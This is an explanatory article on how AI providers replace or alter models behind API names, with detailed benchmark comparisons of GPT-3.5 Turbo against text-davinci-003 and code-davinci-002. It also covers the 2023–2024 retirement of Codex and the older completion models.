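# AI models replaced by versions that did worse on some tasks: text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and later cases

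## What a model name refers to, and what can change behind it

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies run these models on their own machines and sell access to them. Every few months they release new versions and retire old ones, and they usually describe the new version as an upgrade. Sometimes they call it a drop-in replacement, meaning that it can replace another model with little or no change to the customer's software or prompts. Independent tests have sometimes found the new version worse at particular tasks, though often better at others. OpenAI's 2023 move from text-davinci-003 to the GPT-3.5 Turbo models is an early example, with mixed results. In other cases, users complained that a model had got worse while its name stayed the same. Much of the argument over these cases depends on what the name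 referred to in the first place.

### Snapshots and aliases

Software developers use a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. A request can consist of just a model name and a prompt, as in a sample from OpenAI's documentation that names "gpt-5" and asks for a one-sentence bedtime story about a unicorn. The developer gets text back but has only the model's name, because the model itself stays on the company's machines.

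Some model names refer to a snapshot, which is a fixed version of a model. Others are aliases, which the provider can point at a new snapshot. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page lists the alias gpt-3.5-turbo and the snapshots gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, whose names include a month and day. OpenAI says there that snapshots let a developer "lock in a specific version of the model".

For years, a date in a model's name was a good sign that the name referred to a fixed snapshot, but it no longer is. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* page describes a naming change that began with the Claude 4.6 models. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 has no date but refers to one fixed snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-5, which has the same format, is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. OpenAI has made a similar change. The only snapshot on its *GPT-5.6 Sol* page is gpt-5.6-sol,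 which has no date, and the shorter gpt-5.6 is an alias for it. Google promises somewhat less. Its "stable" models "usually don't change", and it replaces the model behind an alias such as gemini-flash-latest with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email. The provider's promise to keep a name fixed is therefore a better guide than a date. Below, "dated name" means any name with such a promise, even if it contains no date.

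A consumer app shows users less than this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, paying ChatGPT users in November 2026 picked "GPT-6" or "Latest" from a menu, along with a level of thinking. "GPT-6" meant the model GPT-6 Sol at most levels and the larger GPT-6 Astra at the level called Pro. "Latest" meant GPT-6.2 for users whose menu already offered it and GPT-6 for the rest, so two people could choose the same label on the same day and get different models.

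### From the request to the answer

A model's output depends on its weights and its serving stack. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model. The serving stack is everything between the weights and the user: hardware, numerical precision, sampling code, hidden instructions and routing.

When a request arrives, the provider looks up which snapshot the name stands for and sends the request to a machine that runs it. Software there may add instructions the user never sees, and it fills in any settings the developer left out. It then splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The machine uses the weights to compute a score for each possible next token, and the sampling code turns those scores into probabilities and draws one token. The machine adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Safety filters may check the text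 during this process.

A dated name, unlike an alias, protects against changes to the model, especially to its weights. Anthropic, for example, commits to not updating "the weights or configuration" of an existing model ID.

A provider can store a model's weights with fewer digits, which is called quantization. This makes the model cheaper to run and changes its outputs a little, sometimes more. Whether a quantized copy is still "the same model" depends partly on definition. Anthropic's promise about configuration would seem to rule out quantizing a model under a fixed ID, but a promise that covered only the weights might not. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) names unannounced quantization as something providers might do to save money, but does not show that any particular company did it.

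A dated name does not fix the sampling code. If the model gives token *i* the score *z*ᵢ, the usual rule for the probability of drawing it is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T*, the temperature, sets how adventurous the choice is. Take two candidate tokens with scores 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1 the program picks the better-scoring token 73% of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. The weights are identical in both cases. Anthropic includes "sampling logic" among the parts that can change under a fixed ID, along with the request router and the safety classifiers. Developers have often set the temperature themselves, but OpenAI does not allow this for GPT-6 Astra.

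Answers also vary when nobody has changed anything. Sampling is deliberately random. Providers also process many customers' requests together in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the computed scores, as does the processor that handles the job. Chauvin and colleagues sent the same one-letter prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks, and the probabilities fluctuated around their averages the whole time. One bad answer today to a prompt that worked yesterday is therefore very weak evidence of a change.

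Changing a model's hidden instructions, usually called the system prompt, can suddenly make its answers very different. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. Developers who use an API mostly write their own system prompt, but in an app the company writes it, and users can't learn anything about it from the underlying model's name, even if that name includes a date.

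Many recent models can also reason at length before they answer, and a setting called reasoning effort controls how much they do. Providers choose the default, which can change between versions. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists the default as "medium" for GPT-5, "none" for GPT-5.1 and "medium" again for GPT-5.5. A developer who had never changed the setting would have turned reasoning off unintentionally by replacing gpt-5 with gpt-5.1 in the code. OpenAI announced the change, but a customer who missed the announcement could easily have thought the new model was weaker. Specifying the reasoning effort in every request avoids the problem entirely. Staying on a dated model name also avoids it, as long as the provider doesn't change that model's default.

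The last kind of change is routing, where the provider passes a request to a different model from the one the user chose. This would break the promise that comes with a dated API name, but it is ordinary practice in apps. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reposted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) that conversations on sensitive topics might switch to another model "on a per-message basis". Usage limits can also cause a switch. According to OpenAI's *Model release notes*, paying users who used up their allowance of GPT-5.4 Thinking began to get answers in March 2026 from GPT-5.4 mini, which they could not select from the menu.

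OpenAI has let developers see some of these changes. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* describes the system fingerprint, a code that is returned with an answer and identifies the "backend configuration" that produced it. Such a code implies that the backend can change while the model name stays the same.

Chauvin and colleagues tested whether models change behind their names. They queried 189 endpoints, each a single model at a single provider, every hour for more than four months and recorded the log probabilities each model gave to possible next tokens. They flagged 37 suspected changes, nearly all in models whose weights are public, and none on the 19 endpoints that OpenAI ran. That is mildly reassuring about OpenAI's API, but the test looked only at the first token after the prompt "x", so it would probably have missed a new safety filter or a change that only shortened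 long answers.

### Why training for one thing can cost another

A language model starts with pretraining, in which a company has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights after each batch to improve its predictions. This produces a completion model, which continues whatever text it receives. The company then fine-tunes the model with a shorter round of training on examples of the behaviour it wants, which turns the completion model into a chat model that answers messages in a conversation format. Fine-tuning usually includes training on human preferences, in which people compare pairs of answers and the company shifts the weights towards the kind they favour. All of the model's skills depend on the same weights, so an adjustment that makes answers more polite also changes weights used for arithmetic or translating Finnish. If the company doesn't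 train or test for those skills, nothing prevents them from getting worse. Chauvin and colleagues note that fine-tuning typically alters all of a model's weights and that fine-tuning in one domain affects answers in others. They cite 2024 work by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training even when the customer doing it didn't intend to.

A lower score after fine-tuning does not necessarily mean that a model has lost a skill. Capability is what a model can do when prompted well, while behaviour is what it does in response to a given prompt. Suppose an old model, asked for 17 × 24, writes out the steps and arrives at 408, but its successor answers at once and gives 398. If the successor arrives at 408 when asked to write out the steps, its behaviour on the original prompt has changed but its capability has not. If it fails however anyone asks,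 lost capability becomes the likelier explanation, although testers may have missed a better prompt. In both cases, a customer whose software sends the original prompt gets a wrong answer. The best-known dispute over GPT-4 in 2023 was about this distinction between capability and behaviour.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage a model gets right. That score depends on the prompt, the answer format and the marking program as well as the model. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. Chauvin and colleagues used 100 of its algebra questions as a cheap way to detect changes in models, and allowed five tokens for each answer. That is enough for a reply of "B", but a model that usually opens with a sentence of explanation would run out of tokens before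 it reached the letter, and would score badly on algebra it could do. Prompt wording can also affect scores, for instance when one version needs an explicit instruction to give only the letter and another does not. OpenAI's *API Overview* warns developers to expect such differences between snapshots and advises them to stay on a fixed version and run their own tests.

### Why companies replace models

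Most of the reasons are practical ones, such as cost and computing capacity. On its GPT-3.5 Turbo page, OpenAI recommends GPT-4o mini as "cheaper, more capable, multimodal, and just as fast". Keeping old models running also takes up machines that newer ones could use. In September 2026 Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to existing users, saying this would help it keep enough capacity for both old and new applications. OpenAI gives the launch of "safer and more capable models" as its general reason for retiring older ones. Providers may also alter a model after someone finds a new way around its safety training.

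A new version can also be better on average and still do worse on some tasks. A company that tunes a chat model for the questions most people ask may well make it worse at labeling chemical data for a laboratory, without anyone intending or noticing the change. A lower score on one test is therefore not a sign of bad faith, but it also doesn't show that the company checked for a decline.

### Three situations

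The cases from 2023 to 2026 fall into three groups, and what an outsider can establish differs a good deal between them.

A developer may announce the date on which a model will be replaced by one with a new name. OpenAI, for example, has told customers that GPT-4.1 will shut down on 14 January 2027 and has recommended GPT-6 Luna in its place. Until then, anyone can send the same questions to both models, and OpenAI advises customers to do so before they switch. The quality of the evidence about how the models compare depends on the tests people choose to run.

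**A new model under an old name.** OpenAI's *Changelog* records that the company pointed the alias chat-latest at a newer model on 7 October and again on 24 November 2026. The model behind a product name can change too. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an update to make that model's answers more focused and more reliable on facts, and the name in the app stayed the same. Users can still compare the two versions if the provider keeps the older snapshot running. When OpenAI moved several audio aliases in January 2026, it listed the previous snapshots for anyone who wanted them back. ChatGPT's menu has no dated versions. Routing also belongs in this group, because the user sees one name and gets another model.

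A provider can change how it serves a model without changing the weights. In February 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster through changes to its serving software, and said, "Model and model weights are unchanged." Anthropic describes the effects of infrastructure updates as "minor differences", but they are not always minor. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in image encoding that had made both models worse at understanding images. It advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations, and did not mention any new weights. After such a change, people can no longer test the earlier version of the service, so they can compare the two only if they saved results beforehand.

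Either of the last two kinds of change can be silent, meaning that the provider does not tell users about it when it happens. A model swap and a fault in the serving stack may then look identical from outside. The log-probability test that Chauvin and colleagues built can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it cannot show which of the two has occurred.

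## GPT-3.5 Turbo as the successor to text-davinci-003

On 1 March 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo, the model that then ran ChatGPT, to developers through its API. Until then, its best GPT-3.5 model on the API had been text-davinci-003, a completion model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences to follow instructions well. *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, OpenAI's announcement, gave a price of $0.002 per thousand tokens, a tenth of what the older GPT-3.5 models cost. OpenAI called the new model "our best model for many non-chat use cases" and wrote that early testers had moved over from text-davinci-003 "with only a small amount of adjustment needed to their prompts". OpenAI edited the page in April 2024 because the API's name had changed, but the "best model" wording is original, since SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted it on launch day.

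OpenAI published no benchmark scores with the announcement, and it didn't list which non-chat uses it had in mind or mention any task on which the new model did worse. It also didn't promise that Turbo was better at everything or that old prompts would work unchanged. Prompts had to be at least reformatted, because text-davinci-003 took plain text and Turbo took a sequence of messages.

Developers could also ask for the snapshot gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, which OpenAI promised to support until at least 1 June.

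### Twenty-four tests under the same settings

The broadest comparison of the two models is in *GPT-Fathom* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Because published scores often come from different prompts and marking rules, Zheng and colleagues ran 24 benchmarks themselves. For each benchmark, they used the same prompt, solved examples and marking program for every OpenAI model. gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 scored worse than text-davinci-003 on seven benchmarks and better on seventeen.

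| Benchmark | What it asks | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions on a passage that need counting, adding or comparing | 56.4 | 39.1 | −17.3 |
| BBH | 23 kinds of hard reasoning puzzle | 69.0 | 63.8 | −5.2 |
| WinoGrande | Which of two options fills the blank in a sentence | 70.6 | 65.8 | −4.8 |
| HumanEval | Write a Python function from its description | 57.6 | 53.9 | −3.7 |
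| WebQuestions | Factual questions | 55.4 | 53.0 | −2.4 |
| AGIEval, English | Questions from human exams | 44.3 | 43.3 | −1.0 |
| RACE-m | Reading comprehension, middle school | 86.3 | 86.0 | −0.3 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia questions | 82.5 | 83.2 | +0.7 |
| Natural Questions | Factual questions | 38.1 | 39.6 | +1.5 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | How toxic the continuations are (lower is better) | 9.6 | 8.0 | −1.6 |
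| RACE-h | Reading comprehension, high school | 79.5 | 81.4 | +1.9 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 49.7 | 51.8 | +2.1 |
| ARC-e | Easier school science questions | 91.5 | 94.1 | +2.6 |
| AGIEval, Chinese | Questions from human exams | 39.3 | 41.9 | +2.6 |
| MMLU | General knowledge, multiple choice | 63.7 | 66.6 | +2.9 |
| ARC-c | Harder school science questions | 79.5 | 82.9 | +3.4 |
| TyDi QA | Factual questions in 11 languages | 16.3 | 21.2 | +4.9 |
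| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 52.2 | 57.4 | +5.2 |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 77.0 | 82.3 | +5.3 |
| LAMBADA | The last word of a passage | 56.2 | 67.8 | +11.6 |
| MATH | High-school competition mathematics | 15.6 | 33.4 | +17.8 |
| HellaSwag | The most sensible ending for a description | 60.4 | 78.9 | +18.5 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 59.4 | 78.2 | +18.8 |
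| MGSM | Similar word problems in ten other languages | 33.7 | 53.5 | +19.8 |

Many of these differences are too small to mean much. On TriviaQA, for example, Turbo leads by 0.7 points when the prompt marks questions and answers with "Q:" and "A:", but text-davinci-003 led by 3.8 when Zheng and colleagues marked the answers with "Answer:" instead. Their MMLU score for text-davinci-003 is 63.7 in the main results and 65.4 in a follow-up with the same number of examples, which cuts Turbo's lead from 2.9 points to 1.2. If anything under three points counts as a tie, Turbo is ahead on nine benchmarks, behind on four and tied on eleven.

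Turbo's big gains look solid. On GSM8K, it scored far higher than text-davinci-003 both when the examples in the prompt included written-out reasoning (78.2 against 59.4) and when they didn't (39.1 against 15.8). On HellaSwag, it led with no examples, with one and with ten. The four clear losses are more complicated.

### What lies behind the falls

The scores depend on the marking method. Zheng and colleagues let each model write free-form answers and used a program to extract the answer from the text. For a multiple-choice question, the program searched for a pattern such as "(A)" and, if it found none, took the first character of the reply. The usual alternative is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to the permitted options, but companies that keep their weights private mostly don't supply those probabilities for the text of a prompt. Zheng and colleagues also think that following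 instructions is an ability worth testing, and they accept that a model that does it badly may score zero.

DROP has the largest fall, and its scoring is unkind to long answers. The score, called F1, measures the overlap between the words of the model's answer and the words of a reference answer. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that the model produced):

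$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the reference answer is "Denver Broncos". A model that writes "Denver Broncos" gets an F1 score of 1. A model that writes "Denver Broncos won this game easily" gets 0.5, because its recall is 1 but its precision is 2/6, even though a reader would accept the answer.

Turbo tended to write longer answers than text-davinci-003. Scale AI's *ChatGPT API* (2023), published the day after the launch, reported a test of 30 questions in which Turbo's answers averaged 156 words and text-davinci-003's averaged 83. (Scale AI sold a tool for comparing models, so it had some interest in customers running such tests.) There are other signs that DROP scores depended heavily on format. The model code-davinci-002, from which OpenAI developed text-davinci-003, scored only 10.7 on DROP but 82.3 on the high-school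 reading test RACE-h, which can be answered with a single letter. A completion model that OpenAI released in September 2023, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, scored 59.1 on DROP. Weaker arithmetic is unlikely to explain Turbo's lower score, since Turbo did much better than text-davinci-003 on GSM8K even without written-out reasoning. Most of the 17-point fall therefore probably came from a change in how Turbo phrased its answers, although nobody seems to have shown this by re-marking them by hand.

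Turbo scored lower than text-davinci-003 on BBH only when the examples in the prompt showed their reasoning. The standard prompt has three such examples, and with it text-davinci-003 scored 69.0 and Turbo 63.8. When Zheng and colleagues removed the reasoning from the examples, the scores were nearly equal, at 51.7 and 51.9. Seeing worked reasoning therefore added 17 points to text-davinci-003's score but only 12 to Turbo's. It isn't clear why, since Turbo made excellent use of worked examples in mathematics and so had no general trouble with reasoning in steps.

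GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 65.8% on WinoGrande, down from 70.6% for text-davinci-003. Guessing gets 50%, so the drop is nearly a quarter of the older model's margin over chance. A typical item has a sentence with a gap and two people or things that could fill it, and choosing between them takes common sense. But *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that Turbo did better than text-davinci-003 on the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older test of much the same skill, when the prompt contained no examples. A general loss of this skill therefore seems unlikely, and the WinoGrande result remains unexplained.

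### One attempt at a program, or a hundred

HumanEval consists of 164 programming problems, each with tests that the finished function must pass. The table gives pass@1, the share of problems a model solves with one attempt; pass@k is the share it solves with at least one of k attempts. Zheng and colleagues generated 100 attempts per problem at a temperature of 0.8.

| HumanEval | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 |
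|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 57.6 | 53.9 |
| pass@10 | 81.3 | 72.2 |
| pass@100 | 89.6 | 78.7 |

The fall in pass@1 is a very weak result because it depends on the temperature setting. At a temperature of 0, where the model always takes the most likely token, Turbo was slightly ahead, 61.4 to 60.1. Text-davinci-003 took the lead as the temperature rose. A developer who wanted one dependable answer would normally choose a low temperature, where switching to Turbo would not have lowered pass@1.

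The fall in pass@100 is three times as large and appears at every temperature above 0 that Zheng and colleagues tried. With a hundred attempts per problem, text-davinci-003 solved 147 of the 164 problems at least once and Turbo solved 129, so the number never solved roughly doubled, from 17 to 35.

To see how the two measures can come apart, let $p_i$ be the chance that a single attempt at problem *i* succeeds. With *N* problems, the expected score is

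$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Extra attempts helped GPT-3.5 Turbo less than text-davinci-003 because Turbo's attempts at a given problem were more alike in outcome. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@100 of 50%. A model with an even chance on every problem also has a pass@1 of 50%, but over a hundred attempts it will almost certainly solve them all. Turbo was closer to the first model than text-davinci-003 was.

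Zheng and colleagues read pass@100 as a measure of "intrinsic ability" and suggest that training on human preferences turns some of that ability into reliability on the first attempt. The scores of OpenAI's models fit this fairly well. For example, code-davinci-002, which had not had such training, scored only 24.2 on pass@1 but 91.5 on pass@100. They also describe Turbo as a smaller model with less intrinsic ability. Pass@100 alone is weak evidence for that, because the March 2023 version of GPT-4, a far stronger model on almost every other test, scored 82.9, also below text-davinci-003. A model can score low because it cannot solve a problem or because it keeps repeating the same wrong approach.

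This mattered only to some customers. Someone who generated dozens of candidate programs and kept whichever passed the tests would have solved fewer problems after the switch. The effect would also have depended on the problems. On MBPP, a set of easier ones, the share solved at least once in 80 attempts fell only from 96.1% to 95.3%.

### Two other comparisons

Ye and colleagues tested the two models on nine language tasks with 21 datasets, using three different prompts for each dataset. The models performed comparably on most tasks. For example, when judging opinions about particular features in laptop reviews, Turbo scored about 86% and text-davinci-003 about 84% with no examples in the prompt. With three examples, Turbo's lead grew to about five points.

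Turbo was worse at three of the nine tasks: reading comprehension (giving a short answer based on a passage), part-of-speech tagging (labeling each word as a noun, a verb and so on) and relation extraction (stating how two things in a sentence are connected, such as a person working for a company). Ye and colleagues observe that Turbo had trouble following the instructions in the tagging task, which explains at least part of its lower score there.

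They suggest that the weaknesses "may be" due to a smaller model and add that the question needs more study. Like Zheng and colleagues, they also describe Turbo as a version of text-davinci-003 that OpenAI optimized for chat. That description fits poorly with their guess about size, because further training does not by itself make a model smaller. OpenAI's announcement did not give the model's size or describe its training.

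*Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the models on 20 datasets without giving them any solved examples. Turbo was clearly better at arithmetic, scoring 78.9 on GSM8K with step-by-step reasoning, against 59.5 for text-davinci-003. Turbo's score was almost the same as in Zheng and colleagues' test. It also did better at dialogue, sentiment and yes-or-no questions about a passage, but worse at summarising conversations and in many of the tests of commonsense, symbolic and logical reasoning.

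In all three groups' reading results, GPT-3.5 Turbo matched or beat text-davinci-003 when the answer was a letter or a yes or no, and did worse when a program compared its wording with a short reference answer. One would expect this if Turbo understood the passages about as well as text-davinci-003 but gave longer answers.

Length does not fully explain Turbo's lower summarization scores. Turbo wrote longer summaries than text-davinci-003, and the scoring rewarded overlap with a reference summary, but when Qin and colleagues told it to keep its summaries short, its scores got worse.

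In the Coin Flip test, the model reads that a coin starts heads up and that some people flip it and others don't, then has to say whether it is still heads up. Asked for the answer directly, text-davinci-003 scored 49.0%, about what guessing would give. Turbo scored 21.8%, so it must have leaned towards the wrong answer or often failed to give a usable one. With step-by-step reasoning, text-davinci-003 reached 97.8% and Turbo 65.8%. Of all the falls in these studies, this is the best candidate for a real loss of ability, because the prompt that ought to have closed the gap still left Turbo 32 points behind. However, Qin and colleagues tried only two styles of prompt, and on another of their tests, which asks for the likelier cause or effect of an event, switching between those styles reversed the models' ranking.

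A higher average score could also hide a loss on part of a task. On a dataset that tests whether a model can tell if one sentence implies another, Turbo scored 85.9% overall, compared with 80.1% for text-davinci-003. Turbo was much better at recognizing when the second sentence followed from the first (92.5% to 70.6%) but worse at recognizing when it did not (78.6% to 90.8%), apparently because it was readier to say yes. A customer using the model to catch claims that a document didn't support would have caught fewer of them after switching to Turbo.

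### When the right answer has the wrong format

Whether a correct but wordy answer should lose marks depends partly on who will use it. *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), a lighter version of Stanford University's benchmark HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), penalises correct answers in the wrong format. It shows each model up to five solved examples and uses generic prompts instead of tailoring them to each model. Chat models were affected most by the penalty because they tended to add explanations. For GPT-4, Claude and PaLM 2, the team added an instruction to some prompts that it was "critical" to copy the format of the examples. This helped, but some correct answers still lost marks.

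A format error can make a correct answer unusable to software. A person reading "The answer is 12, because..." gets what they need, but a program that expects a number may crash or record nothing. In March 2023, many "non-chat use cases" involved software that passed text to a model and used the reply in the next step.

A formatting failure is weak evidence that a model knows less, since customers could often fix it with a firmer instruction or a few lines of code to extract the number. Liang and colleagues ask readers to keep the format rule in mind when interpreting the scores. HELM Lite's results also can't settle the question about the March model, because the Turbo version tested was the June snapshot, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613.

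### When people or models pick the better answer

Another kind of test has a judge pick the better of two replies to the same request, without using reference answers. AlpacaEval, a popular automated version from 2023, used 805 requests of the kind people make of a chatbot. GPT-4 was the judge, and the opponent was always text-davinci-003, which therefore scores 50% by definition. On the leaderboard in *alpaca eval*, the software package's PyPI page, ChatGPT wins 86.1% of the comparisons.

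That result probably overstates the improvement, because Turbo's long answers, which lowered its score on DROP, raised it here. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* includes a warning that the judge may favour longer answers. In an earlier experiment for *AlpacaFarm* (2023), researchers asked gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 to keep its replies under 1,000 characters and then compared them with text-davinci-003's. Language models acting as judges preferred Turbo's replies 61.4% of the time. Human judges preferred them 52.9% of the time, plus or minus 1.7 points, which is close to an even split. Without the length limit, Turbo's win rate against the same opponent was 89%, though the automated judge was slightly different.

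The human judges in that experiment also gave 55.1% to a much smaller model that the researchers had trained, which put it ahead of Turbo. The researchers thought the likely cause was the length limit on Turbo's replies, since both the human and simulated judges preferred longer ones. They did not conclude that their own model was more capable.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, later measured the effect directly on a newer version of the test, where GPT-4 Turbo was the fixed opponent. They had GPT-4 Turbo compete against its own ordinary answers. Asked to be concise, it won 22.9% of the time; asked for as much detail as possible, it won 64.3%. The weights were identical throughout. Their remedy was to model the chance of winning as

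$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(m+\ell+d)}}$$

where *m* stands for the difference between the two models, ℓ for the difference in the length of their answers, and *d* for how hard the particular request is for each. After estimating the three terms from past results, they set ℓ to zero and recalculated the win rates. The gap between the concise and the detailed version shrank from about 41 points to 10. The corrected rankings also agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from anonymous models.

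This is consistent with a real preference for Turbo, since people asking for advice or an explanation often want more than two sentences. But an 86% win rate is no evidence of how well the model tags words or extracts a date, and a low DROP score is little evidence of how useful it was in conversation.

### OpenAI's claim and the scores

OpenAI's claim holds up if read literally. Turbo was both better and cheaper for mathematics, much multiple-choice work, and classification without examples. Its price advantage was a little smaller than it seemed because it used more tokens. At the average lengths Scale AI measured, the text of an answer cost about a fifth as much as before, not a tenth. That was still a large saving, and it would have made Turbo the better choice for tasks where the two models tied.

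The scores show that Turbo could not take over every use of text-davinci-003, and that the "small amount of adjustment" to prompts was sometimes essential. Scale AI had both models sort texts by whether they concerned insider trading. With a prompt that included solved examples (a few-shot prompt), text-davinci-003 got 90.5% right and Turbo 88.4%, so a customer who kept the old prompt would have seen a small decline. Simply removing the examples raised Turbo's score to 91.7%. But Qin and colleagues' attempt to shorten Turbo's summaries made its results worse, and a higher temperature did not bring back the range of programs that text-davinci-003 could find.

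## The retirement of OpenAI's completion models in 2023 and 2024

Customers who disliked GPT-3.5 Turbo could stay on text-davinci-003 for most of 2023. OpenAI closed Codex, its family of models for writing code, to customers sooner, three weeks after Turbo came out. In January 2024, OpenAI also withdrew text-davinci-003 and its other early completion models.

### Three days' notice for Codex

On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI told Codex customers by email that it would end support that Thursday. A copy of the email in *Who is still using Codex?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, lists four models, including code-davinci-002. OpenAI encouraged everyone to switch to GPT-3.5 Turbo and cited "the advancements of our newest GPT-3.5 models for coding tasks", but gave no test results.

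OpenAI's code-davinci-002 was good at much more than code. It was also free, which probably helped make it popular with academics. jkronand (2023), a Twitter user who was writing a tutorial on prompting methods for the GSM8K mathematics problems, complained that all of the past year's papers in that field had used it. *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, an article in the newsletter AI Snake Oil, counted 96 computer-science preprints since August 2021 that mentioned Codex in their abstracts. *Opening up ChatGPT* (2023), a study of how open language models are, estimated that the results of 100 or more papers had become impossible to reproduce.

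These counts come from keyword searches, so they are only a rough guide to how many studies depended on the model. The objection to retiring it doesn't depend on an exact count. AI Snake Oil pointed out that if a researcher repeats an experiment on a newer model and gets a different result, nobody can tell whether the original paper was wrong or the two models differ.

Developers had more practical complaints. One on the forum used prompts of more than 5,000 tokens, which fit within Codex's limit of about 8,000 but exceeded Turbo's 4,096. Another missed "insert" mode, in which the model fills a gap between two pieces of existing code. A third had spent a long time finding prompts that worked with Codex, and neither text-davinci-003 nor Turbo did the same job with them. One developer did find that getting ChatGPT to return only code "wasn't too bad", but that team still had Codex in a live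 product and wanted more time. Willison (2023), in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, thought the short notice was a strategic mistake because it shook people's confidence in OpenAI just as competition was growing.

OpenAI defended retiring Codex by saying it had never been a normal product. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023) quotes OpenAI spokesperson Logan Kilpatrick, who said that Codex had been free and in a limited beta "with heavy rate limits from the get go". That is a reasonable answer to a customer who expected years of support, but it doesn't help someone trying to check a published result.

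The company partly reversed its decision almost immediately. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote, "We didn't realize how much people liked this model", and promised to keep supporting it for researchers. They had to apply through a form, and AI Snake Oil objected that OpenAI had not explained who would qualify or how long the access would last. The model was still running ten weeks after it was supposed to shut down, when OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a fifteen-minute failure on 2 June. OpenAI later set a second shutdown date of 4 January 2024.

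### From code-davinci-002 to GPT-3.5 Turbo

Zheng and colleagues tested both code-davinci-002 and the March snapshot of Turbo under the same settings. Turbo did better on 17 of the 24 benchmarks and worse on 7, the same split as against text-davinci-003. The table shows some of the larger differences, along with all three HumanEval measures.

| Benchmark | code-davinci-002 | gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 | Change |
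|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, pass@1 | 24.2 | 53.9 | +29.7 |
| HumanEval, pass@10 | 68.9 | 72.2 | +3.3 |
| HumanEval, pass@100 | 91.5 | 78.7 | −12.8 |
| MBPP, pass@1 | 67.3 | 82.3 | +15.0 |
| GSM8K | 60.2 | 78.2 | +18.0 |
| MATH | 10.2 | 33.4 | +23.2 |
| AGIEval, English | 48.4 | 43.3 | −5.1 |
| BBH | 71.6 | 63.8 | −7.8 |
| LAMBADA | 84.9 | 67.8 | −17.1 |

OpenAI's advice was good for someone who wanted one working function, because Turbo's first attempt succeeded more than twice as often as code-davinci-002's. The gap was probably smaller at a low temperature, since Zheng and colleagues sampled code at 0.8 and observed that high temperatures hurt models like code-davinci-002 more than others. As with text-davinci-003, the switch was bad for anyone who generated a hundred candidates and tested them all, because code-davinci-002 failed on 14 of the 164 problems and Turbo failed on 35.

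In LAMBADA, a model predicts the last word of a passage, which is very close to what a completion model does in pretraining. The first GPT-4 snapshot scored 78.6, also below code-davinci-002, though it led on the other 23 benchmarks. The lower LAMBADA scores therefore seem to come from chat models being less likely to simply continue a text, not from a loss of vocabulary or understanding. The BBH results are harder to explain. Code-davinci-002, like text-davinci-003, scored about the same as Turbo (52.8 and 51.9) until the examples in the prompt included worked reasoning.

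OpenAI's code-davinci-002 seems to have been especially good at using solved examples. On HellaSwag, it trailed Turbo by 21 points with no examples in the prompt and by six with ten. On the harder ARC science questions, it went from three points behind with no examples to one point ahead with 25. This helps explain why people who studied prompting missed it so much, since many of them were studying few-shot prompts. AI Snake Oil was right that Turbo was worse than Codex in some settings, and OpenAI's claim about coding was also correct, at least for a single attempt.

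### The plan of July 2023

OpenAI gave much longer notice the next time, announcing on 6 July 2023 that it would retire its older completion models on 4 January 2024. It wanted to concentrate its work on its interface for chat models, which by then handled 97% of GPT usage on the API. It also cited "our efforts to optimize our compute capacity", but neither reason concerned the quality of the old models.

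| Retired model | Replacement | How customers would move |
|---|---|---|
| ada, babbage | babbage-002 | Automatically |
| curie, davinci | davinci-002 | Automatically |
| text-davinci-003 and older models trained to follow instructions | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | By changing the model name in their code |

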